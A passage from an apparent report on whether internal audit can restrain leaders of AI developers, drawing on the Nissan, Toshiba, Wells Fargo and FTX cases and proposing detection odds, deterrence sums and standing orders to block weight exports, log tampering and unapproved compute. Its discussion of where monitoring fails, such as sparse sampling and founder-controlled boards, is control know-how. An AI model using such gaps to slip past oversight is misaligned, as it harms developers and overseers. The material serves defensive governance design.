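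In March 2019, a governance committee of outside directors and independent experts reported to Nissan's board that Ghosn had concentrated power over pay and appointments in his own hands, and that some of the head-office departments handling his affairs had become opaque to the rest of the company. Internal audit answered to management and was not an effective check on those departments. Board meetings lasted less than 20 minutes on average, so directors had little chance to ask about them.

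Nissan had statutory auditors instead of an audit committee. In Japan, these auditors can investigate a company's directors but have no vote on the board. One of them, Hidetoshi Imazu, looked into an overseas subsidiary that had paid for homes Ghosn used. His role in uncovering the affair suggests that a right to investigate can be valuable without a vote. But the affair reached a crisis only when company insiders cooperated with prosecutors. The governance committee recommended that Nissan create a board audit committee and have internal audit report to it, and Nissan adopted a committee structure that June.

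An outsider can look for units that the ordinary auditors don't examine, such as a leader's private office or a subsidiary with a vague purpose. At an AI developer, such a unit might be a "special projects" group that has its own computing cluster and reports only to the founder.

Toshiba had an audit committee, but in July 2015 an independent investigation found that the company had overstated its profits by about ¥152 billion over roughly seven years. Successive presidents had set targets that business units could meet only by manipulating their accounts. The corporate audit division reported to the president. Its remit included accounting, but it mostly advised business units on their operations and rarely examined whether their accounting was proper.

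Toshiba's audit committee didn't make up for this. A former chief financial officer chaired it, and it did not take up another member's repeated requests for a review of the computer business's accounts. The affair came to light after Japan's securities regulator began asking questions. Toshiba later had internal audit report to the audit committee instead.

Toshiba's auditors had an adequate remit on paper, so a reader of the company's governance documents would probably have missed the problem. The list of completed audits would have revealed more. An AI developer's board could ask when the auditors last tested a control over the model weights, rather than just advising the security team on how to design it.

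### Wells Fargo and FTX

At Wells Fargo, a US bank, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised. The problem was widely known inside the bank. The chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the board's audit committee and had a department of about 1,100 people, which gave him far more independence and staff than Cooper had.

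In its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (January 2025), the OCC, which regulates US national banks, found that Julian had recklessly failed to plan audits that would detect and document the misconduct, and had failed to escalate it adequately. It also found that the business's monitoring of itself could not replace the auditors' own tests, and that a second auditor, Paul McLinko, had failed to stay independent of the division he audited. The OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million.

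Both men appealed to a federal court. In April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000, and issued a cease-and-desist order against each (OCC, 2025). Later that year the regulator dropped a $10 million penalty against a risk executive in the same affair, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

Julian says he did his job and that the OCC was diverting attention from its own failures. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* quotes a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner argued that management was the problem and that pursuing the auditors gave it a "free ride". The OCC, however, cites a September 2016 email in which Julian doubted that his department had tested for some of the sales activity. The OCC has also admitted that its supervision of the bank's sales practices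 was neither timely nor effective.

No federal court ruled on who was right. The original findings are detailed and followed a 38-day hearing, but the settlements make the case a weak precedent for punishing auditors who keep quiet. It is better evidence that a formal reporting line to the committee doesn't ensure that auditors test a known problem. The warning sign is a risk that everyone rates as high but that auditors check mainly by reading the business's own monitoring reports. At an AI developer, those would be the security team's reports on access to model weights.

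The absence of an internal audit function is easier to spot. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its new managers reported that it had never had one, so no internal auditor could have taken a concern to the directors. Investors could have checked for one by asking for the name of the chief audit executive and the date of the latest report.

| Company | Internal audit's reporting line | What auditors could see | Who helped or stopped them | Warning sign |
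|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Mostly the chief financial officer | The ledger, once they gained access | Audit committee chair helped; chief financial officer asked for delay | Auditors work for the executive who controls the records |
| Nissan | Management | Little of the chairman's own affairs | Statutory auditor and insiders helped; opaque head-office departments got in the way | A leader's office or subsidiary that nobody audits |
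| Toshiba | The president | Accounts were within the remit but rarely examined | Audit committee didn't act on a member's requests | Auditors mostly give advice |
| Wells Fargo | The board's audit committee | Enough to know of the problem, according to the regulator | The regulator blamed the auditors themselves; the chief auditor disputes this | A known risk that auditors don't test |
| FTX | None | Nothing | No function to help or stop | Nobody can name the chief audit executive |

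These cases became public because something went badly wrong. If an auditor quietly persuades a board to stop a chief executive, outsiders may never learn of it, so the cases can't show how often internal audit succeeds. But in these cases, internal auditors working through the board never stopped a chief executive who was still in full control.

### Whether an audit can be fast enough

Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for a rapid review, a figure from the Global Fund, an international organisation that finances health programmes. Such a review gives only limited assurance. Cooper's team was quicker. The public announcement came 27 days after the team first heard of prepaid capacity, but the false entries had begun three years earlier.

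Copying model weights takes far less time. A 500-gigabyte set would take under seven minutes at ten gigabits per second. The developer may then never recover every copy, whereas WorldCom could at least correct its accounts, although its shareholders had already lost their money.

Continuous auditing can raise an alert within minutes, but someone has to be on duty to act on it. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each, or more than half of an eight-person audit team. Blocking access is also management's work, so people outside the audit team, or an automatic system, should do it.

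Auditors contribute more to deterrence, which depends on what a leader expects to happen afterwards. Suppose a leader values a private copy of the weights at 4, on some personal scale, and expects to lose 10 if exposed. They will be deterred if the chance of exposure is above 40%. In the earlier example of 1,200 sessions, a random sample of 60 had only a 5% chance of including the one improper session, so the expected loss was 0.5. Examining every session could raise the chance of exposure well above 40%, provided that the log is complete and the auditors recognise what they see.

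By the same calculation, deterrence can fail when a founder controls the board. The founder might lose only 3 from exposure, so even certain detection would not be enough. The same applies to a leader who plans to leave with the model weights and start a rival company. People also misjudge risks, and someone convinced that they are saving the company may not consider them at all.

Prevention doesn't depend on the leader's motives, but a system that refuses every unapproved export will sometimes hold up a legitimate transfer, and engineers will look for ways around it. For model weights, these drawbacks seem acceptable because a day's delay is minor compared with a permanent loss of control. When misuse continues over months, such as diverting computing power to a private project, later detection still limits the damage, so a developer can rely more on deterrence and obstruct its staff less.

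### Findings that can't wait for a report

Some findings warrant blocking access before the auditors know whether anything improper happened. The audit committee should agree on a list of these findings in advance and give named staff a standing order to block access when one arises.

| Finding | Immediate action | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved export of weights is under way, or a copy has turned up outside approved storage | Cut the connection, suspend the accounts involved and isolate the copy | The export system automatically, then the security officer on duty |
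| Someone has switched off logging or deleted entries | Suspend that person's power to change the logs, and save the outside copy | The custodian of the second log |
| A live model has an unreviewed change to its training or standing instructions | Return to the last approved version | The engineer on duty for releases |
| A leader is using a model without safeguards and no approved project covers it | Suspend the exemption, leaving ordinary use in place | The security officer on duty |
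| A large unapproved computing job is running | Save its state and pause it | The manager of the computing cluster |

Other findings can go through the usual process. If a founder has an old permission that nobody has used, the security team can remove it that week. If a finished session lacked approval but did not export or change anything, a block would achieve little, so the auditors can ask for an explanation.

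Most of the people in the last column work for the chief executive. The standing order should therefore say that only the audit committee's chair or a named deputy can lift a block on a leader, and that nobody may punish an employee for applying a block in good faith. Automatic blocks are better, because no employee has to refuse the chief executive in person.

Blocking a leader's access will alert the leader, who may start destroying evidence. The second copy of the logs should therefore stay beyond the leader's reach at all times, so that nobody has to choose between stopping an export and preserving the evidence. A malicious employee or a hostile director could also misuse the power to block leaders, so each block should cover only the access in question and expire after, say, 72 hours unless the chair renews it. The auditors can then examine the block and the event that caused it, including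 whether the person who applied the block had good reason.
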